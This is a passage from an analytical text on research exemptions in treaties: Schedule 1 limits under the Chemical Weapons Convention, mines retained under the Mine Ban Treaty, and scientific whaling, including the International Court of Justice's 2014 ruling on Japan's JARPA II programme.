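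Belgium, Finland and Serbia missed the deadline of 2 October 2025, Belgium by more than a month. All three declarations still arrived before the year they covered. Compliance was worse with the deadline for declaring past activities, which applies to industrial chemicals as well as Schedule 1 chemicals. Of the 90 states that eventually declared relevant activities for 2024, 21 were late.

Neither Germany nor Russia is among the 24. A country may be absent because it makes no Schedule 1 chemicals, because it makes them only in small laboratories that it does not have to declare, or because it is hiding a site. Several governments accuse Russia of running a secret chemical weapons programme, but its absence from the list is not evidence of that, any more than Germany's is. Routine inspections do little to reveal hidden sites, because inspectors go to the sites that states have declared.

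Britain publishes more detail about its own sites. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the country's single small-scale facility is at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory. OPCW inspectors visited it in 2025 and left no unresolved issues. The visit was the 23rd Schedule 1 inspection in Britain since the treaty took effect in 1997. Until 2009, two British organisations made Schedule 1 declarations each year, and inspectors came once or twice in most years. Since 2010, only one organisation has made them.

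According to the report's yearly figures, inspectors have made one Schedule 1 visit to Britain in every odd-numbered year since 2013 and none in even-numbered years. The annex allows the OPCW to vary the number and timing of inspections according to the risk, so it could send inspectors in an even-numbered year. But a dishonest government that noticed such a pattern could expect to have about two years after each visit to remove evidence of violations.

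The British report contains no production amounts. The OPCW receives those figures, but a member of Parliament who reads the report can't tell whether Porton Down made 50 g of Schedule 1 chemicals or 50 kg. Governments have some reason to keep such details private, since an enemy who saw a list of the chemicals a country tests its masks against might learn which ones it hasn't tested. But without the figures, outsiders can't judge whether the one-tonne limit is close to what states actually make or far above it. If every state makes less than 20 kg a year, the parties could cut the limit to a tenth of its present size without stopping any legitimate work.

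### Laboratories that the OPCW does not see

A laboratory that makes less than 100 g a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes is exempt from declarations and inspections, so the state doesn't have to tell the OPCW that it exists. Together, 100 such laboratories could make almost 10 kg a year, about as much as the additional protective site is allowed to make. But a government that wanted 10 kg for a weapon would probably not split the work among 100 laboratories, because too many chemists would know about it.

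The exemption's 100 g limit is more useful against armies than against murderers, because an army would need far more than that to fight with chemical weapons and a murderer needs far less. The people who poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 carried their nerve agent in a perfume bottle. A limit low enough to rule out an amount that small would also have stopped a good deal of medical research.

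Governments can keep track of small laboratories themselves. Britain requires a licence to produce, possess or use Schedule 1 chemicals, with a few exceptions. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that Britain licensed 11 organisations for pharmaceutical, medical or research work in 2025 and allowed two of them to produce the chemicals. Only one British organisation made a Schedule 1 declaration that year, so the two producers presumably work below the 100 g threshold, if they have made anything.

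Licence holders must report their production and use to the national authority every year. Britain needs this information because the one-tonne ceiling covers chemicals in small laboratories as well as those at Porton Down. But Part VI does not require a government to report the small laboratories' figures to the OPCW, and does not mention national licences for them. A country with no licensing system could honestly declare its larger sites and still not know how much it holds in total.

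The parties could lower the threshold to 10 g, but more laboratories would then need a facility agreement, two declarations a year and 180 days' notice before starting work. A hospital researcher who wanted 20 g might well give up. The parties have had to relax the notice rule once, for tiny shipments of saxitoxin. A less burdensome change would be to require each state to license its small laboratories and send the OPCW a single yearly total. The totals would show if a country's undeclared work had grown from a few grams to several kilograms, though they would not expose a laboratory that lied to its own government.

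### Chemicals that are not yet on the list

The limits in Part VI apply only to chemicals on Schedule 1, and governments have been slow to update it. Soviet chemists developed a family of nerve agents known as Novichoks during the Cold War, and the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov publicly described the programme in the 1990s. Governments did not agree to add Novichoks to the schedule until November 2019, the year after attackers used one in Salisbury. They added some carbamate nerve agents at the same time. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, and the OPCW's current text records no other amendment to the schedules since the treaty opened for signature in 1993.

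Novichoks were already banned as weapons before they were added to the schedules in 2020, because the general purpose criterion covers toxic chemicals whether or not they are on a schedule. The schedules specify which chemicals states must declare and let inspectors check.

The additions changed the rules for defensive laboratories. Before June 2020, a state that made a Novichok to test its detectors did not have to meet Schedule 1's limits on amount and place. Afterwards it had to make the agent at one of its two protective sites and declare it. This also made some breaches easier to prove. If a military laboratory now makes 5 g of a Novichok anywhere else to test its detectors, it has broken the rules even though the purpose is permitted. In 2018, anyone objecting to the same 5 g would have had to argue that the purpose or the amount was wrong.

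A state with a secret weapons programme would have declared nothing before or after the change. Listing a chemical also has a drawback, because a public list of the chemicals that need the tightest controls shows which chemicals work as weapons. Even so, 27 years was a long time to wait for the first amendment.

### Land mines and the "minimum number absolutely necessary"

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which bans antipersonnel mines, has a research exemption with no numerical limit. Article 3 lets a state keep the "minimum number absolutely necessary" for training people to detect, clear or destroy mines, and for developing better ways of doing so. Each state works out its own minimum, so this limit is not necessarily stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne ceiling.

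The number of mines that states keep varies widely. Landmine Monitor, a research project of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, tracks the treaty. Its *Major Findings* (2025) counted 62 states that kept mines under the exemption. Bangladesh and Finland each had more than 12,000, and another 21 states had more than 1,000 each. Angola disposed of its last 511 in 2024, although it still had minefields to clear. Some of the variation may reflect differences in how many people each country trains and whether they practise on live mines, but it is hard to believe that Bangladesh's minimum is more than 12,000 if Angola's is zero.

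Landmine Monitor's *Mines Retained for Training and Research* (2021) identified seven states that had never reported using up any of their retained mines, including Djibouti and Togo, which first declared theirs in 2003. Trainees can practise finding the same mine many times without exploding it, which might justify keeping a few dozen but would not easily justify keeping thousands.

Still, states now keep far fewer mines under the exemption. Eighty-eight states originally kept 1,177,703 mines between them, and by June 2021 they had destroyed 88% of these. The wording of Article 3 may be part of the reason, but publicity probably helped. States report their retained mines publicly, so campaigners can compare countries and press governments to explain their stocks, which nobody can do with the British figures for Schedule 1 chemicals.

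The retained mines also seem to have been of little use as a secret arsenal. Finland has since left the treaty, as have Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026). Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, criticises the government's plan to buy new ones. The mines Finland had kept for training come to little more than 1% of that million. Finland's stock, one of the two largest under Article 3, was therefore far too small for what its army wanted, and Finland left the treaty openly instead of stretching the exemption.

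A fixed cap would have made Article 3 of the Mine Ban Treaty easier to enforce. If the drafters had set it at 1,000 mines, 23 states would have been in breach on the 2025 figures, with no need to debate their training programmes. But the other 39 states might have treated 1,000 as an allowance and kept more than they do now. The Chemical Weapons Convention guards against this by requiring a state to justify what it holds below the ceiling, though a similar duty in Article 3 has not stopped Bangladesh from keeping more than 12,000 mines.

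## Granting and reviewing permits for scientific whaling before 2014

The Mine Ban Treaty lets a state keep only as many mines as it needs for training and research. The 1946 whaling convention sets no such limit on research whaling, and its original text did not require a government to show anyone its plan before issuing a permit.

### A clause from 1937

The first whaling convention, in 1931, had no research exemption. Caddell (2014) notes in *Science Friction* that some governments added one on their own, notably the United States in the law that put the convention into effect. In 1937, governments wrote an exemption into a new treaty. Article 10 of the Marine Mammal Commission's *Agreement for the Regulation of Whaling* lets a government grant special permits to "kill, take and treat whales for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it "thinks fit", and exempts that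 whaling from the whole agreement.

The 1937 agreement banned killing grey whales, right whales, calves, mothers with calves, and blue whales under 70 feet long. A biologist studying how whales grow or breed might need a scientific permit to obtain some of these animals, because commercial whalers could not lawfully supply them.

Article VIII of the 1946 convention repeats the 1937 agreement's research exemption almost word for word and adds some duties, including the rules on processing whales and reporting permits. The 1937 agreement had a general duty to make full use of every whale, but that duty arguably did not cover research whaling, which was exempt from the agreement. Under Article VIII, a government has to report a permit to the International Whaling Commission only after granting it. It also has to pass on research results at least once a year, as far as practicable.

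The drafters also changed a few words that may have mattered more. In 1937, exempt whaling had to follow "the terms in force under this article", which could mean just the terms of the permit. In 1946, it had to follow "the provisions of this Article", which allow permits only for scientific research, so a whaler could obey every condition of a permit and still fall outside the exemption. The drafters may only have been tidying the sentence, but they made it easier to argue that a permit alone was not enough.

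The words "thinks fit" in Article VIII apply to the number of whales and the other conditions. The article does not define scientific research or name anyone to decide whether a programme qualifies. Japan and its critics disputed how far Japan's own judgement counted until the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014.

Before the moratorium, governments mostly used the exemption on a small scale. Japan issued permits for three right whales a year from 1961 to 1963, according to Caddell. WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures* puts Japan's total at 840 whales in the 31 years before the moratorium, or about 27 a year. But in 1957 Norway made the first accusation of abuse, saying that the Soviet Union was using research permits to enlarge its catch. Commercial whaling was still legal then, so a government could have a motive to misuse the exemption even without a complete ban.

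### Review without a veto

The commission decided in 1962 that governments should consult its Scientific Committee about proposed permits. In July 1979 it added a fuller rule, paragraph 30, to the convention's Schedule. No government objected, and the rule took effect on 24 October.

Paragraph 30, set out in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1979), requires a government to submit a proposed permit before issuing it, early enough for the Scientific Committee to review it and comment. If the next annual meeting would be too late, the commission's secretary sends the proposal to the Committee's members by post. The paragraph does not require the government to wait for a favourable opinion or respond to criticism.

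Since the mid-1980s the Committee has also worked from guidelines. The version in force in 2005, known as Annex Y, covered research that would help manage a whale stock, help reassess the moratorium or meet "other critically important research needs". The commission endorsed a replacement, Annex P, in 2008. The International Whaling Commission's *Revised Annex P* (2012) is much more demanding than paragraph 30.

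| | Paragraph 30 (1979) | Annex P (2012 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | State them | State them, with figures where possible |
| Catch | Give the number, sex, size and stock | Also describe the sampling method and, where appropriate, its statistical power |
| Need to kill | Not covered | Explain why non-lethal methods or existing data are not enough |
| Duration | Not covered | Give a time frame with intermediate targets |
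| Effect on the stock | State the possible effect | Simulate it, including what happens if the programme continues past its planned end |
| Outside scientists | State the opportunities for foreign scientists to take part | Describe the provisions for co-operative research |
| First reviewer | The Scientific Committee | A small panel of invited experts |
| Power to refuse a permit | None | None |

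Annex P improved the review of scientific whaling proposals. A government submits its proposal at least six months before the Committee's annual meeting. The Committee's leaders choose the panel, with an emphasis on experts from outside the Committee. Scientists from the programme present the proposal and answer questions, but they normally leave while the panel discusses it and writes its report. The Committee can comment on the report but not amend it, so members who dislike the panel's conclusions cannot weaken them.

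But the review came late. The 2012 text lists three past or planned panel reviews, none of a new proposal. A panel had reviewed Japan's North Pacific programme in 2009, when it had been running for years. The commission planned to review Iceland's programme in February 2013, more than five years after its last catch. The third review, of Japan's second Antarctic programme, JARPA II, was due in early 2014, after eight seasons of whaling. The panels would have been most useful for examining programmes before anyone killed a whale, but the commission had apparently never used them that way before the court's ruling.

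### JARPA

JARPA, Japan's first Antarctic research programme, began in 1987–88, the first season in which the moratorium bound Japan. According to the International Court of Justice, the 1987 plan proposed killing 825 Antarctic minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year. Its purpose was to estimate the size of the minke stock and provide a scientific basis for settling the dispute over the moratorium. The Institute of Cetacean Research's *Scientific contribution from JARPA/JARPAII/NEWREP-A* (2017) lists the programme's main objectives as collecting biological data for managing the minke stock and learning how separate the populations were, what part whales play in the Antarctic ecosystem and how environmental change affects them.

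Japan then dropped the sperm whales and cut the minke sample to 300, explaining that a longer programme could get accurate results from smaller yearly samples. This is statistically reasonable, but it means the number of whales killed each year depended partly on how soon the government wanted an answer, which Article VIII also left the government to decide.

From the 1995–96 season, Japan raised the sample to 400 minke whales, plus or minus 10%. *Total catches since 1986*, the commission's record, shows that whalers killed between 438 and 452 minke whales in nine of the ten seasons that followed, and 389 in the other. If they had been aiming for 400, they should have fallen short about as often as they went over. Over the ten seasons, they killed 367 more whales than samples of exactly 400 would have required, which is almost an extra season's catch. The record includes whales that crews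 shot and then lost, which may explain why some totals exceed 440. A drafter who allows a margin above a limit should expect people to treat the top of the margin as the limit.

The record gives a total of 6,816 minke whales for JARPA's 18 seasons, while the court's figure is "more than 6,700". The average of about 379 a season was roughly 14 times Japan's yearly research catch before the moratorium, if WWF's figure is right, but only about a fifth of the 1,941 minke whales Japan had taken in each of its last two commercial seasons in the Antarctic. JARPA therefore kept a whaling fleet working in the Antarctic, though on a much smaller scale than the commercial hunt.

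### Why criticism changed so little

Governments nominate most of the Scientific Committee's members, so a government that issues permits can nominate scientists who support them. A few such scientists may be enough to prevent a united verdict. According to the International Court of Justice, when members disagree, the Committee generally reports their different opinions to the commission rather than adopting the majority's view. The commission may therefore receive opposing assessments of a programme even if most of the Committee thinks it is worthless.

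Nick Gales, the chief scientist of Australia's Antarctic programme, had been an active member of the Committee for about a decade when he gave evidence against Japan. In *Statement by Dr Nick Gales*, Gales (2013) recounts that when Japan first proposed JARPA, several scientists wrote papers arguing that its methods could not show how the death rate of minke whales varies with age. Japan disagreed at first. It later changed how it analysed the data, but still collected them by killing whales. Gales adds that 18 years of JARPA proved the critics right.

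Japan told the court that in 2010 the Committee had accepted an estimate of the natural death rate based on JARPA data. The judges declined to decide whether JARPA had made a scientific contribution.

Gales blames the deadlock over JARPA on the program's unclear objectives and its scientists' unwillingness to engage with evidence against it. Gales rejects strong feelings about killing whales as the cause, because the Committee had worked through other bitter disputes, including one over how to calculate commercial catch limits. In those disputes, members had to support their objections with evidence, and the Committee planned further work to settle the point.

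Gales was Australia's witness, so he was not neutral. But the voting custom gave the programme's defenders little reason to compromise, which would have caused trouble even if every member had argued in good faith. The Australian Antarctic Division's *The laws of whaling* quotes Gales as saying that people often dismissed criticism as political, which made many scientists reluctant to take sides. Some suspicion was natural, since governments opposed to whaling also nominate scientists to the Committee.

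Japan submitted its plan for JARPA II in March 2005, before the Committee had carried out its final review of JARPA. Sixty-three of the Committee's participants refused to review the new plan until they had assessed the results of the old one. Japan issued the first permits that November anyway. The final review of JARPA took place in December 2006.

Australia later argued that Japan had also broken paragraph 30 by not submitting each year's permits for review. The court found that one review of a multi-year plan was enough and that Japan had met the requirements.

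The commission itself could do little more, because its resolutions do not bind governments. In a 2003 resolution, which Caddell quotes, it called scientific permits "contrary to the spirit of the moratorium". The United States tried economic pressure. In April 1988, President Reagan imposed sanctions that would have cut Japan's fishing rights in American waters, but Japan's allocation there was already zero that year, so the sanctions cost its fishing industry almost nothing. Reagan decided against trade sanctions, which might have hurt Japan more.

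### The other national programmes

Several countries issued research permits after the moratorium, but Japan killed far more whales under its permits than the others did. This comparison is based on adding up the special-permit entries in *Total catches since 1986*, which include lost whales.

| Country and area | Years | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, Antarctic (JARPA only) | 1987–2005 | 6,816 |
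| Japan, North Pacific | 1994–2013 | 4,391 |
| Iceland | 1986–1989 | 362 |
| Iceland | 2003–2007 | 200 |
| Norway | 1988–1994 | 289 |
| South Korea | 1986 | 69 |

In the first six years of Japan's North Pacific programme, whalers killed 499 whales, all minkes except for one Bryde's whale killed by accident. In 2000 Japan began a second phase that added Bryde's and sperm whales, and from 2002 the whalers also hunted sei whales. The yearly catch rose from about 100 in the late 1990s to 377 in 2005.

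Norway had objected to the moratorium, so it could lawfully hunt whales commercially, which it did until 1987 and again from 1993. In between, it issued research permits, under which whalers never killed more than 95 whales in a year. The last research catch was in 1994. By 1998, Norway's commercial catch had reached 625 whales.

Iceland had not objected to the moratorium, and its research permits began as soon as the moratorium applied in 1986. It ended the programme in 1990 and left the commission two years later. After rejoining with a reservation to the moratorium, Iceland issued permits for minke whales from 2003. It resumed commercial whaling in 2006 and made its last research catch in 2007.

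In both countries, research catches ended a year after commercial whaling resumed. This looks suspicious, since a scientific question does not disappear when a commercial hunt reopens, but there is an innocent explanation. Scientists can take samples from whales that commercial crews have killed, and under Annex P, governments should consider this before proposing a research hunt. The pattern is still a useful warning to drafters. If people stop applying for research permits once the ordinary activity becomes legal again, a reviewer should ask what the permits had been for.

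### Who paid and who decided

The Japanese government issued JARPA's permits to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation set up in 1987. According to evidence before the International Court of Justice, the government also subsidised the institute and supervised its work. Governments often fund and supervise research, but a funding agency does not normally also decide whether its own project is exempt from an international ban.

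Sales of whale meat helped pay for the research. Article VIII allows this, and Japan told the court that it was common in fisheries research. But the sales gave the institute a reason to prefer killing whales to studying them alive. An adult Antarctic minke whale weighs 8 to 10 tonnes, while a skin sample from a living one provides some of the data but no meat to sell. The sales also gave the institute a reason to resist a smaller sample, even if it would have been statistically sufficient.

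Iceland's programme depended on a market abroad. The commission had recommended in 1986 that the products of research whaling be used "primarily for local consumption". The Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by campaign groups, says that Iceland nevertheless exported most of its products to Japan.

Australia argued that Japan's aim from the beginning had been to continue whaling, and that it had used research as a disguise. In 1983 a Japanese official described the government's goal as "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". The following year, a study group commissioned by the government recommended scientific whaling "in order to continue whaling in the Southern Ocean".

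Japan replied that Australia had taken these statements out of context. Governments had justified the moratorium by arguing that they knew too little about whale stocks to manage commercial hunting. The moratorium's text required the commission to keep it under review using "the best scientific advice", and to assess its effects by 1990. A country that wanted to resume whaling therefore had a good reason to start collecting data as soon as possible.

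This is a fair answer to the claim that Japan had no scientific reason for JARPA. The two motives are also compatible, because a government could want the data in order to reopen the hunt. But it is a weaker defence of JARPA's length and methods. By the 1990 deadline, JARPA had completed three of its 18 seasons. In 1994 the commission agreed on a new way of calculating catch limits. According to Australia, the new method did not need the kind of data that JARPA obtained by killing whales. Japan disputed this, saying the method required "a huge amount of scientific data". In 1995 Japan raised the minke sample from 300 to 400.

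The Japanese government could have weakened the financial incentive without amending the convention. Article VIII let it decide where the proceeds went, so it could have sent the money from the meat to the national treasury and given the institute a fixed budget, regardless of how many whales its ships killed.

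## Judging whether a programme is research: the International Court of Justice on whaling

Japan replaced JARPA in November 2005 with JARPA II, a larger Antarctic programme with no end date. Its scientists planned to kill 850 Antarctic minke whales a year, plus or minus 10%, as well as 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. In May 2010 Australia sued Japan in the International Court of Justice, arguing that JARPA II was commercial whaling in disguise. Australia could sue because both countries had accepted the court's jurisdiction, Australia in 2002 and Japan in 2007. The main question was whether Japan had issued permits for the programme "for purposes of scientific research", as Article VIII of the whaling convention requires.

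Japan gave the programme four aims: to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model how whale species compete for food, track shifts in the boundaries between whale stocks, and improve the method for managing minke whales. The work on competition drew on the krill surplus hypothesis, which holds that earlier whalers killed so many fin and humpback whales that minkes had more krill to eat and grew in number. As the larger whales recover, minkes may decline again.

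### The court's test

Japan first argued that the judges could ask only whether its decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings it accepted a stricter test, which Australia and New Zealand supported, of whether the decision was objectively reasonable. Japan's lawyers said this meant "supported by coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence".

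The court held that Article VIII lets a government refuse a permit or set the conditions it "thinks fit", but that whether the whaling is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception".

The judges then asked whether the programme involved scientific research and, if so, whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research. To answer the second question, they examined whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. They expected the government that had issued the permits to explain the objective basis for its decision.

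They declined to define scientific research. Australia had proposed four criteria, based mainly on the evidence of its expert witness Mangel:

- defined and achievable aims that contribute to knowledge important for managing whale stocks
- appropriate methods, with killing only where nothing else would work
- peer review
- no harm to the stock

The court thought these criteria described well-conceived research, not what the treaty meant by scientific research, and it offered none of its own. The judges accepted that JARPA II could "broadly be characterized" as scientific research because its scientists were systematically collecting and analysing data. A badly designed study can pass this part of the test, so the case depended almost entirely on the second question.

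Australia had also cited resolutions of the International Whaling Commission to argue that Article VIII allows killing only as a last resort. The court replied that many of these resolutions had passed without Japan's support and so did not show that the parties agreed on what the treaty meant. In his separate opinion, Judge Greenwood (2014) counted 40 resolutions that Australia relied on, of which only ten had passed by consensus. One that criticised JARPA II had passed by 30 votes to 27. Still, Japan accepted that it had to give due regard to the commission's recommendations, and the court later used this concession against it.

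The court also held that officials' motives do not determine whether a programme is scientific. Governments often pursue several goals at once, and a programme can be scientific even if an official hopes it will keep a whaling fleet in business. But such hopes cannot justify killing more whales than the research needs, because the stated aims alone have to justify the whole programme. For the same reason, a government may not raise the catch to pay for the research.

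In October 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary committee that the programme was necessary "to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat". Australia could have built its case on that statement if the test had been about motives, but the court gave it a minor role. Japan had argued that commercial whalers hunt only valuable species while researchers also take less valuable ones, and the judges cited the statement as evidence that minke whales were valuable. Under a test of motives, officials would soon learn not to say such things in public, but a court can assess a programme's design even if they keep quiet.

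The judges listed seven elements that a reviewer may examine:

- the decision to use lethal methods
- the scale of the killing
- the way the scientists chose the sample sizes
- the gap between the target and the actual catch
- the time frame
- the scientific output
- the degree of cooperation with related research

They did not rank these elements or say how many a programme may fail. They also ruled out asking whether the aims are worth pursuing and whether the design is the best available, though a scientific reviewer would normally ask both.

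### How many whales a study needs

The two sides argued most about sample sizes. According to the court, Japan's scientists arrived at theirs in five steps:

1. List the things to measure, such as the pregnancy rate.
2. Decide how to get the data.
3. Calculate how many whales each measurement would need under different assumptions.
4. Pick one number, or a range, for each measurement.
5. Settle on one total for the species.

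Australia did not dispute the equation that the scientists used in the third step. It objected to how they had chosen among the results.

The pregnancy rate shows how much room they had. The scientists wanted to know whether the share of mature female minkes that were pregnant was changing from year to year. In a small sample the share goes up and down by chance, so they needed enough whales to tell a real trend from luck. How many is enough depends on how long the study lasts, how fast the rate is changing and where it starts. If the rate starts at 90%, the figures in Japan's plan work out as follows:

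| Yearly fall to detect | Whales a year over six years | Six-year total | Whales a year over twelve years | Twelve-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,617 | 9,702 | 213 | 2,556 |
| 1.5 points | 663 | 3,978 | 87 | 1,044 |
| 2 points | 348 | 2,088 | 45 | 540 |
| 3 points | 138 | 828 | 18 | 216 |

To detect a fall of 1.5 points a year, the longer study needs 87 whales a year, compared with 663 for the shorter one. Although it lasts twice as long, it kills about a quarter as many whales in total.

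The yearly sample can be so much smaller because two effects combine. Over twelve years the scientists collect twice as many yearly samples, so each can be about half the size. The pregnancy rate also has time to fall by 18 points instead of 9, and detecting a change twice as large takes roughly a quarter of the sample. Together these effects cut the yearly sample from 663 to about an eighth of that, or 83, which is close to the plan's figure of 87.

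The size of the yearly fall matters for the same reason. A six-year study needs 348 whales a year to detect a fall of 2 percentage points a year, but 1,617 to detect a fall of 1 point. The number also depends on the starting rate. If 80% of the females are pregnant at the start instead of 90%, the six-year study needs 1,089 whales a year to detect a yearly fall of 1.5 points.

None of these choices is wrong in itself. A short study gives an earlier warning, which could justify a larger catch if the stock might be in trouble. The judges said they could not decide whether one research period or rate of change had scientific advantages over another.

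### Fitting the sums to a number picked in advance

Suppose an official wants a catch of about 850 minkes and asks a scientist to justify it. The twelve-year study won't work, because detecting even the smallest fall in the table requires only 213 whales a year. Over six years, detecting a 2-point fall requires 348, which is still too few. But detecting a fall of between 1 and 1.5 points over six years requires between 663 and 1,617, a range that includes 850. The scientist can then write the plan in the opposite order, starting with the six years and the rate of change and ending with the catch, and the arithmetic will be correct.

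JARPA II's scientists chose six years and recommended 663 to 1,617 whales for the pregnancy rate. Australia argued that they had "retro-fitted" their figures in this way. It could not prove what the scientists had intended, but it could point to a pattern in the six measurements they used to set the minke total, which included the age at which whales mature, the thickness of their blubber and the level of contaminants. The court observed that the choices of rate and degree of change consistently led to about 850 whales, and that the plan properly explained the choice for only one measurement, the age at maturity.

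Japan also kept changing its explanation for the six-year period. In its written case, it said that its ships visited each area only every other season, so a shorter study would give fewer than three data points per area. At the hearings, it first said that the period matched the programme's six-yearly review, then withdrew that explanation and said that the period matched the review period for the commission's method of setting catch limits. Japan's expert witness, the Norwegian scientist Lars Walløe, called the choice of six years "arbitrary". He also had the impression that funding had influenced the sample sizes, though he saw nothing wrong with that.

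Such a pattern can also have a more innocent cause. Researchers often start with the sample they can afford and work out what they could detect with it. This is respectable if they say so, because a reviewer can then judge whether the result is worth the cost. Japan did not defend its figures that way. Mangel testified that a smaller catch would give nearly the same accuracy, and Japan did not refute this.

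The court did not find that Japan had worked backwards, but it said that the missing explanations lent support to Australia's claim that it had. To catch this kind of fitting, a reviewer should ask for the whole table of results, including those the applicant did not use, and the reasons for each choice.

### Fin whales and humpbacks

For fin and humpback whales, Japan's scientists chose a twelve-year study period, explaining that a six-year study would require large samples. They calculated that they would need at least 131 whales of each species a year to detect a particular change in the age at maturity, but then set the sample at 50. Japan never explained whether they had accepted less accuracy or had decided to look for a bigger change.

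Walløe told the court that the fin whale proposal was "not very well conceived". Most of the fin whales live north of the research area, and the ships could handle only the smaller ones, so the scientists could not take a random sample. Japan itself had named random sampling as a feature that distinguishes research from commercial whaling.

These problems also weakened the case for killing 850 minkes. Japan had justified the larger minke catch mainly by the new research on the ecosystem and on competition between species, which required data on all three species. If the fin and humpback samples were too small to be useful, that research could hardly justify taking so many minkes. The different study periods added to the problem, because Japan planned to review the programme after six years, when the fin and humpback studies would be only half finished.

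### Lethal methods and the increase from 400 to 850

The judges accepted that JARPA II's scientists had to kill some whales. Both sides agreed that nobody can examine the internal organs or stomach contents of a living whale. The experts disagreed about how reliably a whale's earplugs show its age, and the court left that question to scientists.

The court criticised Japan for not studying non-lethal alternatives. When a judge asked what analysis it had done before setting the sample sizes, Japan cited two documents. One was a single page from 1997 that summarised a disagreement in the commission's Scientific Committee. The other was an unpublished 2007 paper about the earlier programme, JARPA, and it dated from two years after JARPA II began. The paper argued that whale research is costly and that lethal methods, which could recover the cost, were therefore "more desirable". Neither document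 considered whether scientists could kill fewer whales and take more skin samples from living ones.

Japan also struggled to explain why it had doubled the minke sample from JARPA's 400. It described JARPA II as more ambitious but also told the court that the research items and methods were "basically the same". It had started JARPA II before the final review of JARPA because waiting would have left a gap of one or two years in the data. Whalers killed 853 minkes in the first season of the new programme's two-year trial phase. The judges asked why, if continuity was so important, Japan had not kept to JARPA's maximum of 440 during that phase.

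### Targets and results

After the first season the whalers never reached their minke target again.

| Species | Yearly target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850, plus or minus 10% | About 450 a year on average, with a low of 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50, after two trial seasons with a target of 10 | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50, after two trial seasons with a target of zero | None |

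Japan attributed its low catches to a fire aboard its factory ship and sabotage by anti-whaling activists. The court accepted that sabotage could have reduced the minke catch in some seasons, but noted that whalers had taken only 505 and 551 minkes in the two seasons before the sabotage Japan described. The fire happened in the first of those seasons, and Japan did not say how long the ship was out of action. Japan had spared the humpbacks at the request of the commission's chair, although it went on issuing permits to kill 50 a year.

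Although Japan was accused of killing too many whales, the court also objected to how it responded to catching fewer than its target. Japan had left its aims and targets unchanged for years while insisting that the research was still on course. It said it could make up for the smaller catch by running the study for longer or accepting less accuracy. But if either was acceptable, Japan could have planned for a smaller catch from the start.

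By the time of the ruling, whalers had killed about 3,600 minkes under JARPA II. Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, one using data from seven minkes and the other from two, and neither related to the programme's aims. It also listed eight papers that it had submitted to the Scientific Committee, but six of these were reports on the voyages. A six-year study produces its main results at the end, so a lack of papers before then is weaker evidence against it, but JARPA II's first six-year phase had finished in 2011.

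The judges discussed the remaining elements only briefly. They thought a time frame with intermediate targets would have suited a research programme better than an open-ended one. They had also expected more cooperation with other scientists studying the Antarctic ecosystem, and Japan's examples of cooperation all came from JARPA. Walløe suggested that foreign researchers would be reluctant to work with the programme because it killed whales. This is plausible, and such reluctance would not be evidence that the research was a sham.

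### The ruling

The court found by 12 votes to 4 that JARPA II's permits did not fall within Article VIII. It concluded that the evidence did not establish the programme's design and implementation as reasonable in relation to its aims.

The judges read the moratorium as covering all whaling except genuine research under Article VIII and subsistence hunting by aboriginal peoples, so they did not have to decide whether JARPA II was commercial. Once they found that its permits fell outside Article VIII, the moratorium applied, whatever Japan's real purpose had been. Under a narrower reading, a government could have escaped both the research rules and the moratorium by running a programme too poorly designed to count as research and not profitable enough to count as commerce.

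Greenwood, who voted with the majority, described Article VIII as "a shield, not a sword". It protects a whaling state from the convention's other rules only while the state keeps to the article's terms. Greenwood therefore saw no need to accuse Japan of bad faith, and did not think it had shown any.

The Court rejected, by 13 votes to 3, Australia's claim that Japan had breached its duty to submit plans for review. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari*, one of the three dissenters argued that Japan had complied in form but not in substance. The majority said, however, that Japan would have shown cooperation by considering a revised plan for review, since the whaling had departed so far from the original. Still, a government can meet this duty by submitting its plan on time and receiving comments, even if the programme fails the main test.

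### An unfair presumption?

Abraham (2014), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Abraham*, agreed with much of the court's approach, including its view that a government cannot decide for itself that its whaling is research and its decision not to define the term. But Abraham thought the court had wrongly put the burden of proof on Japan. International courts presume that states act in good faith, and Australia was in effect accusing Japan of bad faith by claiming that its research programme was a front for commerce. Abraham argued that Australia should therefore have needed strong evidence. Instead, the court had asked Japan to justify its numbers and had counted every gap in the explanation against it.

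*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada* (2014) went further and would have left the design of the research primarily to the government granting the permits. That government would answer to the commission and its Scientific Committee, which have the expertise that judges lack. But neither body can refuse a permit, and the Committee had been divided over Japan's whaling for almost two decades.

Abraham describes the court's method accurately. The judges asked whether Japan had "demonstrated a reasonable basis" for its sample sizes. But there were good reasons to ask Japan. Its scientists had made the calculations, and none of those who designed JARPA II testified. Australia could show that the choices were unexplained, but it had no access to the scientists' discussions. Japan had also accepted a test that required coherent reasoning, and a court cannot apply that test unless someone supplies the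 reasoning.

The method carries a risk for honest applicants, because a sound programme with poor paperwork could lose. The court admitted that a lack of transparency does not necessarily mean that a decision lacks scientific justification. A government can reduce the risk by writing down its reasons when it makes the plan, which costs little compared with sending a fleet to the Antarctic.

Abraham proposed a more lenient test, under which a programme would fail only if its methods were manifestly unsuitable for its aims or its sample manifestly excessive. The fin whale work might have failed even this test, since Walløe thought the sample too small to give significant results. But the minke catch would probably have passed. Walløe had estimated that detecting a change over six years would take about 900 whales a year, and Abraham thought the court should have given this estimate substantial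 weight.

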